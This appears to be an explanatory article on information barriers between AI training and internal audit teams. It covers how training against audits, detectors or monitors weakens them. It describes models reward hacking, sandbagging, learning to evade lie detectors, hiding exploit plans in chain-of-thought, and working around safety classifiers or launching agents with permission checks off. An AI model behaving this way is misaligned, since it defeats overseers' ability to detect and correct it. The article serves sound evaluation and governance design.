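# Firewalls between training teams and internal audit teams at AI developers

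## The two teams and what a firewall between them separates

Companies that develop large AI models usually have some employees who train a model and others who audit it. The training team chooses the data, rewards and methods that shape the model. The audit team checks whether the model is safe and does what the company intended, or checks how the company handles its risks, and reports what it finds. A firewall, also called an information barrier, is a set of rules and technical controls that limits what passes between the two teams, so that the trainers cannot influence the audit's findings or tune the model to pass.

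The arrangement matters because outsiders do only a small part of the checking. Anthropic ran most of the tests of its September 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in-house, according to their *System Card* (2026). A system card is the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model. Kumari's *US AI accord* describes the same pattern across the industry, where a developer can end up as both the creator and the main assessor of its technology.

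### How a developer trains a model

Anthropic trained the September models on public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, after cleaning and filtering this material. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. This gives it broad knowledge of language and the world but does not make it a dependable assistant.

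The developer then moves to post-training, which pushes the model towards the behaviour the company wants. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a grader (a program or another AI model) scores the attempt. The training algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The people who write the tasks and the grader therefore shape what the model learns, sometimes in ways they did not intend. If a grader gives full marks to any program that passes a handful of tests, for example, the model may learn to write programs that pass those tests and do nothing else, a fault known as reward hacking.

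The training team periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point in training. Anthropic calls these copies snapshots. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model can do when it does not refuse.

### How a developer audits a model

Before release, testers ask two broad kinds of question about a model. Some are about capability, such as whether the model could help a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Others are about alignment, meaning whether the model has goals or habits that its developer did not intend. An investigation of a model's alignment is called an alignment audit.

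The alignment assessment in Anthropic's September card illustrates the methods. Anthropic ran an automated behavioural audit, which scores the model on traits such as cooperation with misuse and misleading users. It also analysed the model's internal workings and looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Finally, it monitored the model's use by Anthropic staff, and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers and very rare ones in which it launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. People at the company then had to judge what a rate like that means for release, and a firewall protects that judgement as much as the measurement.

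### Where training and auditing touch

In practice, training and auditing overlap for most of a model's development. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the company generally tests several snapshots for dangerous capabilities during training, and bases its final judgement on the release candidate together with the trend across the earlier snapshots. The training team can still change the model when results from an early snapshot arrive, which lets it repair faults but also gives it a chance to train towards the test.

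A development evaluation is one the training team runs and uses to improve the model, while an assurance evaluation is one a separate group runs, on material the trainers have not seen, to inform a release decision. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that the people who build a model often test it at checkpoints themselves. He argues that they have strong incentives to develop and deploy quickly, and may unknowingly play down a worrying result. He adds that a separate team might run assurance evaluations before deployment.

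Auditors also examine the training, so the overlap runs in both directions. Anthropic's September alignment assessment includes a review of training data that covers reward hacking, lying in training tasks, and "grader awareness", where the model writes in its reasoning about how its answer will be scored. An auditor needs access to the training team's records to look for any of this.

Sometimes the two activities also share a department. Anthropic describes its Alignment team as developing methods, environments and datasets for training Claude, and also as testing that its models remain honest and harmless. It is unclear from that description whether the same people do both jobs on the same model, but a firewall at a company organized this way would have to separate people within the team.

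### Separation of duties

Other fields have long dealt with the problem of people approving their own work. A government clerk who can both approve invoices and send out payments could invent a supplier, approve its invoice and pocket the money. The State of Arizona's *General Internal Controls* (2015), part of the accounting manual for the state's agencies, requires each agency to ensure, as far as practicable, that no one person controls all parts of a financial transaction. In particular, the agency must keep custody of an asset separate from the approval of transactions that acquire or dispose of it. Accountants call this separation of duties. When the duties are split, the fraud requires two people to collude, and a second person can catch an honest mistake.

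The same principle, applied to AI, means that no person or group should both train a model and approve it. But the accounting example shows why splitting the jobs may not be enough. If the approver examines only invoices above $5,000 and the clerk knows this, the clerk can submit two false invoices for $3,000 each. The duties are still separate, but the check fails because the clerk knows what it covers. A training team that knows the contents of an audit can undermine it in a similar way, even if nobody on the team intends to cheat, because training can raise a model's score on a familiar test without fixing the underlying fault.

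### Two meanings of "internal audit"

People use the phrase "internal audit" in two ways, which can cause confusion here. In corporate governance, Schuett explains, it means a specific function, usually a team, that evaluates whether a company's risk management, control and governance processes are adequate and effective. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors, typically to the board's audit committee. It is the "third line" in the three lines model, a common scheme for dividing up risk work. Schuett distinguishes the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large the risks are, from the head of internal audit, who tells the board how far to trust that report.

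Outside corporate governance, "internal audit" loosely means any audit by a company's own staff, whatever they examine and whoever receives the result. Engineers who test whether a model deceives users are internal auditors in this sense. An internal audit function in the corporate governance sense would more likely check whether the company ran the tests it promised in its safety policy, and whether those tests can support the conclusions executives draw from them.

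AI developers mostly have internal audit in the loose sense. Schuett found that leading developers did not seem to have set up an internal audit function, though he relied on public information and said that companies might have one under another name. About a year later, Gomez, Buick and colleagues wrote in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that developers commission outside tests of particular capabilities and obtain security certificates, but that there is little evidence that anyone provides assurance about company-wide governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. Neither paper can rule out arrangements that a company keeps private.

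This may be changing. According to Gomez and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, requires a company to assign responsibility for assessing whether its risk processes work. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body, but the company can choose who does the assessing. In the United States, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists the accord's four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team that determines whether the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the reports of both the internal team and the external auditor. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in December to form the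 internal team and hire the auditor by the end of that month. They also aim to have the board committee meet by January 31, 2027.

An internal team whose reports reach a board committee more closely resembles corporate internal audit. But the accord carries no penalties, and the four layers described in the National Law Review don't specify who hires or pays the internal team.

A firewall has to account for both kinds of internal audit: testing models and examining how the company handles the results. Engineers who test models may discover that a model is deceptive. If their manager then rewrites the finding, more testing will not reveal the change, so the board needs someone whose job is to examine how the company handled the result.

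### Three separations at an invented developer

This section uses an invented company, Larkfield, to show what a firewall can separate. Larkfield has a training team of 150 people and an audit team of 20. The audit team tests checkpoints during training and writes a report before each release. The chief executive decides whether to release the model, and a board of directors oversees the chief executive. At first, the heads of both teams answer to the chief executive, who also sets their budgets and pay.

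If Larkfield announces that its audit team is "independent", it might mean any of three things. One is separation of information, which limits who can see the tests. Larkfield could store the audit prompts and scoring rules where the training team cannot open them. The training team then has no direct way to train the model on those prompts, or to adjust a reward until the model passes.

It might instead mean separation of authority, or who commands and pays the auditors. Suppose the tests remain secret, but the head of training decides the auditors' bonuses. An auditor who finds a serious fault two days before a launch then has a personal reason to call it minor. Secrecy doesn't remove that incentive, so Larkfield would have to change who gives the auditors their orders and appraises their work. Corporate internal audit does this by reporting to the board.

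Finally, Larkfield might mean separation of people and tools, which limits who and what can serve both teams. Without it, an engineer could design a reward in March, move to the audit team in June, and by September be judging the behaviour that reward produced. Larkfield might also use the same AI model as the grader in training and the judge in the audit. If that model marks confident answers as correct even when they are wrong, training will teach the new model to sound confident, and the audit will score it highly for doing so. The audit's verdict would then be wrong even though nobody had leaked a test or pressured an auditor.

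None of these measures replaces the others. Keeping the audit prompts secret doesn't prevent a manager from suppressing the results, and letting auditors report directly to the board is of limited use if their only tool misses the same problems as the grader.

### Why the barrier is not the same in both directions

The firewall should restrict information mainly in one direction, so that the audit team can see a great deal of the training but the training team sees little of the audit.

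One reason to let auditors see the training is that some safety claims are about the training. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) list two claims supporting the view that its models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. The first is that the specific training processes were somewhat unlikely to produce it, and the second is that it is unlikely to be present given the alignment assessment. An auditor who saw only the finished model could assess the second claim but would have little evidence about the first. Published training summaries would not provide that evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training summary in Anthropic's card for those later models and the summaries in earlier cards.

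Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late for some dangers, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and wants earlier access for itself, so it is not neutral. Still, OpenAI has since accepted part of the argument. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes terms that include access to checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, as each assessment requires. One claim Apollo will examine is that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert oversight. If outside assessors need such material to test a claim like this, an internal audit team needs it too.

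Gomez and colleagues point out that giving auditors technical information improves the audit but also increases the security risk, because more people can then leak or lose it. This is a reason to control how auditors handle training records. Larkfield, for example, might let them read its training data and grader code only on company machines.

The training team does need to hear from the auditors about faults in order to repair them. Larkfield's auditors might tell the trainers that the model sometimes claims to have finished a task when it has not. They would withhold the prompts that exposed the fault, to reuse on the repaired model.

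## Why training against an audit weakens it

Larkfield's auditors withhold the prompts that exposed a fault because training on them can make the test less useful. A test is useful as evidence only if a faulty model would probably fail it. If the training team rewards a model for passing the test, the model may lose the fault, or it may keep the fault and lose only the behaviour that the test detects. The score rises either way, so the auditors can't tell from the score which happened.

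A developer whose model fails an audit can discard the model and train a new one, or keep training the same model until it passes. Both approaches end with a model that passes, but the remaining risks can be very different.

### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that 20% of the candidate models Larkfield might train are misaligned. The audit team's test flags 80% of the misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 200 are misaligned. The test flags 160 of these and misses 40. It also flags 40 of the 800 sound models and passes the other 760.

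If Larkfield discards every flagged model, 800 remain, and 40 of them (5%) are misaligned. The company can train replacements and test them in the same way. As long as each new model has an independent 20% chance of being misaligned, the misaligned share of accepted models stays at 5%. The test therefore cuts the risk from 20% to 5%, and Larkfield needs an average of 1.25 training runs per accepted model.

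Now suppose Larkfield keeps all 1,000 models and trains the flagged ones until they pass. The 40 misaligned models the test missed remain. Of the 160 it caught, a fraction *h* learn only to pass, and training repairs the rest. If the extra training does not harm the sound models, the misaligned share is 4% + 16% × *h*.

| What Larkfield does with flagged models | Misaligned share of accepted models |
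|---|---|
| Discards them and retrains independently | 5% |
| Trains them to pass; all are repaired (*h* = 0) | 4% |
| Trains them to pass; one in 16 only learns to pass (*h* = 1/16) | 5% |
| Trains them to pass; half only learn to pass (*h* = 1/2) | 12% |
| Trains them to pass; all only learn to pass (*h* = 1) | 20% |

Training on the test therefore beats rejection only if it repairs more than 15 of every 16 misaligned models the test catches. If it repairs none, Larkfield is back at the 20% it would have had with no test.

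Another drawback, which the table doesn't show, is that once every model passes, Larkfield can no longer use the test to find the ones that are still misaligned. If *h* is one half, the company has 120 misaligned models, and running the same test again would flag none of them.

These results also depend on the test's detection rate, which a real company would have to estimate. The post *calibrating alignment evals* notes that a 97% pass rate means something very different when the test catches 60% of faults than when it catches 99%. In Larkfield's case, rejecting models that fail the test would leave 9.5% of accepted models misaligned at a 60% detection rate and about 0.3% at a 99% rate.

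### Whether a new attempt is a fresh start

A 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argues for using a misalignment test to reject models rather than to train them. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* assumes that nine out of ten training ideas produce a misaligned model, and that the test is right 90% of the time for aligned and misaligned models alike. A developer that tries one idea after another until a model passes ends up with an aligned model half the time. A developer that penalizes models during training for failing the test probably gets an aligned model only about 10% of the time.

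The 50% follows from probability theory, while the 10% is a judgement about how training behaves. That judgement depends on the example's assumption that a misaligned model that fails the test needs only a tiny change to its weights to pass.

The post illustrates this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first person who manages it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so someone who speaks no French can get a translation from a chatbot before reaching him. A training team that can see the audit is like the people who read Bob's poster.

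This argument's weak point is its assumption that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A commenter on the post objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, because many will work if alignment is easy and almost none will if it is hard. The author agreed that testing matters only when some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work, even if alignment is easy.

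This objection changes Larkfield's numbers considerably. Suppose the 20% is the chance that the company's training method is bad, in which case every model it produces is misaligned. If the first model fails the audit and Larkfield retrains with the same method, a second model that passes has about a 46% chance of being misaligned, compared with 5% in the first example. If Larkfield keeps retraining until a model passes, the overall risk returns to 20%, the same as with no audit. Larkfield can still learn from a failure, however. A single failed audit raises the chance that the method is bad from 20% to 80%, so Larkfield should change the method before it tries again.

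A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, makes a similar point about learning from failures, and also disputes the claim that training on a test is always worse. (A proxy is something measurable that stands in for alignment, such as a test score.) The reply uses the odds form of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes)

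In Larkfield's first example, the odds before the test are 4 to 1 in favour of a sound model. A sound model passes 95% of the time and a misaligned one 20% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds by 4.75, to 19 to 1, or a 5% chance that the model is misaligned. If training on the test makes every model pass, the multiplier drops to 1. Training can then match the result of rejecting models that fail only if it raises the starting odds to 19 to 1.

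The reply gives reasons to think training might sometimes do this. A model early in training may be too weak to circumvent a test, so pressure to pass could shape its values before they settle. Cost also matters, because a developer might be willing to discard a few $10 billion runs but not a hundred, and a developer that can afford only one run cares most about the odds on the first attempt. Neither post reports an experiment, so the size of *h* remains an empirical question.

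### Picking the best of many scores

Even a developer that uses a test only to reject models can weaken it by using it too often. In Larkfield's first example, a misaligned model has a 20% chance of passing. If the training team submits ten slightly different checkpoints of such a model, and the test's errors are independent across checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes is about 89%, even though nobody has seen a question or trained on an answer.

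Scores alone can mislead in the same way. Suppose the audit team gives a test of 100 pass/fail items to 100 checkpoints, each with a true pass rate of 50%. Most will score within a few points of 50%, but if their errors are independent, the luckiest will score about 62% or 63% on average. A training team that sees the scores and picks that checkpoint has a model that looks about 12 points better than it is and will fall back to about 50% on fresh questions. With 1,000 items instead of 100, the gap shrinks to about four points.

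The problem gets worse when a team uses the scores to decide what to build next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and a holdout set of another 10,000, set aside for checking. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels, chosen at random with equal probability, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier that scored over 63% on the holdout set.

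In *The reusable holdout*, a plain-language account of his joint research, Hardt (2015) explains that a holdout score is trustworthy only while the model is independent of the holdout data. That independence ends as soon as a team changes its model in response to a score. In one of his examples, which is close to an AI developer's situation, a company that repeatedly uses an internal benchmark to check improvements before deployment may eventually find the benchmark unreliable.

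The researchers' remedy was an algorithm that sits between the analyst and the holdout set and compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, the analyst receives a figure with random noise added, and the answer uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering. According to Hardt, the number of times an analyst can safely use the holdout grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size.

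The mathematical guarantee doesn't fully carry over to an alignment audit, because it applies to averages over random samples, while auditors often write scenarios to look for particular faults and may have only a few hundred of them. The broader lesson still applies. If a firewall hides the questions but the training team receives every score to two decimal places, the team can still tune against those scores.

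### How much damage reuse does in practice

In theory, using a test's scores to guide training can make those scores much less accurate. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard results. If a team chooses *k* models without regard to a test of *n* items, the error in their scores can be on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). If the team uses earlier scores to construct later models, the error can be on the order of √(*k* / *n*). For 100 models and 10,000 items, ignoring constants, the error is about 2 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second.

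Researchers who looked for this damage in well-known benchmarks mostly found much less, partly because models tend to resemble one another. Mania and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers and found that, on average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. A hundred checkpoints from one training run are probably also alike, and will tend to be lucky on the same questions, so the 62–63% in the example above overstates what Larkfield would see. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study of about a hundred contests on Kaggle, a machine learning competition site. The study used fresh test data and found little evidence that entrants had substantially overfitted to the original tests.

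More recent evidence is consistent with this. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 small models to measure the effect of choosing training settings, such as the learning rate, by their test scores. In each run they tried 30 combinations of settings, then compared the one that did best on the test with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing by test score inflated scores on every benchmark. But on one image benchmark, it gained nothing in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods had picked the same combination. For 20 of the 24 pairings of model and benchmark that they report in most detail, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of models barely changed.

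This is good evidence that reusing a test does not always invalidate it, but there are two reasons not to rely on that evidence too heavily when designing an audit. The first is that rankings matter less to an auditor, who usually needs to know whether one model's rate of bad behaviour is below some limit. If every model's score is inflated equally, the ranking stays the same, but an unsafe model can still pass.

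The second is that choosing among a few dozen settings is a weak way to fit a test. Fregonara and colleagues also trained models directly on the test data to see how far overfitting could go. Accuracy reached 100% on both image benchmarks and at least 98.9% on the language tasks. Tuning had only modest effects by comparison, which supports the forum post's claim that selecting with a test is different in kind from training on it.

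Commercial developers have stronger incentives than academics to pick a flattering score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous models. It reports that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To estimate the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, so the gap is about what luck would produce, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained several places. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

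Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on data from the Arena. When they raised its share of the training mix from zero to 70%, their model's win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Material similar to the audit questions may therefore be enough to produce this kind of improvement, even if a training team never sees the questions themselves.

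### Experiments on training against a detector

The studies above measure accuracy and popularity. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a problem closer to that of an alignment audit by training models against a lie detector.

The researchers began with about 65,000 examples, each containing a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They used 5% of these to build a lie detector, a simple classifier based on a model's internal activity. Simulated raters then scored the remaining answers with the detector's help. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie the detector caught lost 1 point, and a lie it missed earned 2. The researchers trained models on the resulting preferences, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, and measured how often the finished models lied on questions they had held back.

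The outcome depended heavily on how good the detector was. In one training method, the model wrote its own answers and learned from their scores. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, this method produced models that lied in the great majority of their answers, over 85% in the worst cases, and the detector used in training almost always missed those lies. When the detector caught 95% of lies, only 8% of answers were lies. A second method, in which the model learned from a fixed set of answers, kept deception below 25% for detectors of realistic accuracy. Penalizing the model for drifting away from an honest starting point also helped when the detector was weaker.

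In the Larkfield example, *h* can be high or low depending on the accuracy of the test, the training method and how much training lets the model change. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, and separate monitoring that plays no part in training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

Cundy and Gleave's result doesn't provide a value of *h* for a real audit. The experiment rewarded an undetected lie twice as much as the truth. No developer would do that deliberately, but raters create much the same incentive when they prefer a reassuring answer and can't tell that it is false. The models were small and had already been trained for honesty. Cundy and Gleave are unsure what would happen with larger ones. Detectors seem to work better on larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn evasion.

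Cundy and Gleave describe a related experiment in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model when its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, revealed a plan to exploit its grader. The model's reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor. This is one reason it mattered that graders at Anthropic accidentally had access to models' reasoning during training. Both experiments show that a model can learn to hide what its training penalizes, even when its trainers want the opposite.

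### Acting on a finding without using up the test

A company could protect its tests perfectly by never telling the training team anything, but then the faults its audits found would not get fixed. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a misalignment detector is useful partly because researchers can test fixes against it, and perhaps even train against it. This is more useful when the detector is more robust.

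FAR.AI, the non-profit where Cundy and Gleave work, takes a similar view in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025). It argues that reliable lie detection would let developers find alignment failures, correct them and try again, as engineers do with other machine learning problems, whereas without it they have one chance to get alignment right. FAR.AI adds that the research does not yet support using detectors to produce alignment.

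Some evidence suggests that training on a detector's output can fix the underlying fault. Cundy and Gleave obtained mostly honest models this way under the right conditions. They also cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who used a detector to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

If Larkfield trains a model against an alarm and the alarm stops, the training may have removed the fault or taught the model to evade the alarm. The company needs other evidence to tell which happened.

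A developer can reduce the problem by fixing the cause of a fault and leaving the test out of training. Suppose the auditors report that a model claims to have finished tasks when it hasn't. The trainers search their own records and find a grader that gave full marks to any answer ending in a confident summary. They correct the grader and retrain from an earlier checkpoint. The trainers learned from the audit where to look, but the model was never rewarded for passing it. The reply on the Alignment Forum recommends something similar, which is to use good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas are bad, then drop those ideas.

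Larkfield will also need new tests, because even a general description of a fault reveals something about the test that found it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and, after each round, letting developers use the old one for tuning and replacing it with a new one for the real check. Some AI developers, including Google, already hold tests back from their model teams.

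Using the earlier numbers, suppose Larkfield trains its flagged models until they pass, with *h* at one half, so that 12% of its models are misaligned. The auditors then apply a new test with the same error rates and discard any model that fails. If the new test catches evasive models as often as other misaligned ones, the misaligned share of accepted models drops to about 2.8%, lower than the 5% from rejecting on a single test. Rejecting on both tests would lower it further, to about 1.1% if their errors are independent, but would take more training runs.

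But if the two tests look for the same signs, a model that has learned to pass the first may also pass the second. In the worst case, every evasive model passes and 9.5% of accepted models are misaligned. To prevent this, the second test has to look for the fault in a different way as well as being kept secret.

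## What the training team may see of the audit

A second test catches an evasive model only if nobody has trained the model on that test, so Larkfield has to decide what its trainers may learn about the auditors' work. The test questions clearly need protection, but an audit also produces other material that could help a team tune a model to pass. The trainers need some of that material to repair faults.

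### What the audit team holds back

In an alignment audit, a prompt is often a whole scenario, with instructions, invented files, simulated tools and scoring rules. The audit team withholds all of this, because a trainer could rebuild most of the test from the invented files alone.

A transcript records the scenario and everything the model did in response. It is the most useful thing for an engineer looking for a fault, but it reveals the prompt. It can also end up in the training data by accident if the company trains on records of its models' conversations.

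Some audits use a detector, such as the lie detectors that Cundy and Gleave studied. Trainers can train a model against a detector without knowing how it works, by running it on the model's answers and rewarding those it doesn't flag. Larkfield therefore has to restrict who can run the detector as well as who can read its code.

Google describes a rule of this kind for the monitors that watch its Gemini 4 Argon model. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the company's October 2026 safety report, which says Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, so that the model's chain of thought stays useful for spotting misalignment. Google does use the monitors' signals to harden its systems, which is closer to fixing a cause than to rewarding a model for passing. But the word "avoid" leaves room for exceptions, and a written rule may fail without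 a technical control to enforce it, because access can be granted by accident, as happened when Anthropic's graders gained access to models' reasoning.

Pass marks are a harder case, because trainers need to know what standard the model has to meet. Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety*, a guide for outside developers, recommends that teams compare a model with its launch criteria throughout training, which requires them to know the criteria. Who sets the mark, and when, probably matters more than whether trainers can see it. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), expert teams developed the child safety thresholds that the model had to meet before launch. If a training team could negotiate the threshold after seeing its result, hiding the prompts would achieve little.

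Auditors may also build practice models with a deliberate fault. Larkfield's auditors might train one to lie about its sources, then count how often their test catches it. This could produce an estimate like the 80% detection rate in the earlier example. A trainer with access to the practice models could use them to find training methods that hide the fault from the test without removing it. The data that produced the fault also needs protection, since it could teach the same fault to other models.

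### Restricting and recording access

Larkfield could store its audit material in an account that only named members of the audit team can open. But most companies have administrators who can open any account, so the audit team would also encrypt the files and hold the keys. A log would record who opened each file and when. It would be of little use unless someone outside both teams read it regularly.

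Running the test could also expose the auditors' prompts to the training team, because the servers that run the model may store every prompt they receive. To prevent this, Larkfield would need to give the audit team its own copy of the model, on servers whose records the training team can't read.

The auditors can also place a long random string in every test file and search the training data for it before each training run. Finding the string would show that a file had leaked. Failing to find it would be weaker evidence that nothing had leaked, because someone could have paraphrased the scenario or copied it without the string.

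### Google's development and assurance evaluations

Google has described a barrier between trainers and testers since its first Gemini report in 2023. In that report, Google divides its safety tests into development evaluations and assurance evaluations.

The Gemini team designs the development evaluations itself or takes them from academic benchmarks. It uses them throughout training for "hill-climbing", which means making repeated changes that each raise a score. A group outside the model development team runs the assurance evaluations, usually at the end of a training run or another key milestone. Google described the datasets for the assurance evaluations as "strictly held-out" and said only high-level insights went back into training.

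*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, by Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues at Google (2024), describes assurance evaluations as "arm's-length" tests of critical safety categories, with prompts that the development team can't access.

The researchers designed assurance evaluations this way to address two known problems. Test material can enter the training data (contamination), and a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target (Goodhart's law).

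The barrier that Weidinger and colleagues describe protects the prompts more than the methods. Google's safety teams often used automatically graded benchmarks for both kinds of evaluation, so a weakness in the grading could affect both. They also used human testers who adapted their approach to Gemini's replies. Such testing has no fixed list of prompts to leak, but the transcripts still show what the testers tried.

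Google's guide for developers, last updated in November 2024, repeats most of the 2023 description but calls the assurance datasets "strictly managed" instead of "strictly held-out". The new term is weaker, since a held-out dataset is kept out of training, while a managed dataset could be any dataset with rules about its use. The edit alone is little evidence that the advice has changed, because the guide still tells developers to make sure assurance data isn't used to train the model or other classifiers, and still limits feedback to high-level insights.

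The guide's recommendation to use public benchmarks for both development and assurance evaluations fits less well with a barrier, because no company can hide a public benchmark from its own trainers. At best, it can filter the questions out of the training data. The guide also doesn't define a "high-level insight". Both "the model sometimes invents facts" and "the model invents facts when its search tool returns an error" might qualify, but the second would help a training team much more.

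Google's more recent model cards describe the division differently. A model card is a short public account of how a developer built and tested a model. The Gemini 3 Pro card, from November 2025, lists development evaluations, human and automated red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and ethics and safety reviews before release. It doesn't use the term "assurance evaluation" or mention held-out data. Specialists outside the model development team carry out the human red teaming, and the development team receives "high-level findings".

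Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) repeats the wording about red teaming and refers readers to the earlier card for the general approach. Google's public descriptions therefore kept the separation of people and the limit on feedback until at least February 2026. By thezvi's account, the October 2026 card for Gemini 4 Argon lists a similar mix of evaluations. The Gemini 3 Pro card omits the explicit promise about held-out data, but it presents its list as incomplete, so Google may still run assurance evaluations under the old rules.

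Outsiders have few ways to check what a training team sees of an audit. In April 2025, Google told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through assurance evaluations before its release. A week after first saying so, the company still hadn't published a model card. The published card for Gemini 3 Pro gives content safety scores from automated development tests, which the company uses to improve the model, but only brief conclusions from the human red teaming. Readers can't tell from it who had access to the red team's prompts, how many versions of the model the team tested, or what the model team heard back.

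### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that could give outsiders stronger evidence. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. Google's partners are the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. The setup hides the evaluator's prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluator.

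Previously, either the evaluator had to send its prompts to the developer and rely on contracts and a promise not to log them, or the developer had to hand over its weights and risk losing intellectual property. The pilot uses Google Cloud's Confidential Space to run the test in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents private even from the machine's operator.

In a typical system of this kind, the two sides first agree on a program to run the test. The hardware loads the program into the enclave and produces a signed fingerprint of it. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program it approved, and only then releases the key to its own encrypted material. The program decrypts the prompts and the weights inside the enclave, runs the test, and sends out only the results that both sides agreed to share.

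The announcement describes the design but gives no scores, so it offers little evidence of how well the method performs. The partners must still place some trust in Google, which supplies both the model and the cloud service. The fingerprint reduces the trust they need, but an error in the enclave's design or in the agreed program could still expose the prompts.

A company could use the same technique between two of its own teams, but only to hide the auditors' prompts from the trainers. Larkfield's auditors should still be able to examine the weights, because some of their methods read the model's internal activity. An enclave would hide the prompts better than ordinary access controls, since neither an administrator nor a server log could reveal them. If the program also recorded a fingerprint of the weights, Larkfield's board could confirm that the company released the same model the auditors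 tested.

At Larkfield, however, both teams work for the same chief executive, who could order the audit team to give up its key, whereas Google can't give that order to the Singapore AI Safety Institute. An enclave also can't stop an auditor from describing a scenario to a colleague over lunch. Setting one up for every exploratory test would probably be slow, because each new method would need a new program to be approved. The technique looks most useful for a fixed final test of the model Larkfield intends to release.

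### How often a test may run

An enclave can hide the questions, but a training team can still tune a model to the results. Larkfield can limit this by restricting how much each result reveals and how many times the team can submit a model.

Suppose any model that breaks Larkfield's safety limit has a 1% chance of passing anyway, because the test happened to draw questions that suited it. The trainers may submit up to five models, hear only "pass" or "fail", and stop at the first pass. Whenever they submit another model, all they have learned from the test is that every earlier one failed, so they could have planned all five in advance. The chance that an unsafe model gets through is therefore at most 5 × 1%, or 5%.

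Now suppose the trainers hear an exact score out of 100, and a model needs 95 to pass. There are 95 failing scores, from 0 to 94, and the trainers could prepare a different second model for each. After only two submissions, the guaranteed upper limit on the risk is 1% + 95 × 1%, or 96%, which is almost no guarantee. This is the worst case, and the benchmark studies in the previous section suggest that ordinary reuse usually does much less damage. But Larkfield can easily avoid the problem by not reporting exact scores.

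A cap on submissions can't make up for a weak test, such as the earlier one that missed 20% of misaligned models. Larkfield could also require the trainers to explain what they fixed before each new submission, which would discourage them from submitting slightly different checkpoints until one passes. At a developer like Anthropic, which tests several snapshots during training, the count of submissions would have to start well before the final audit.

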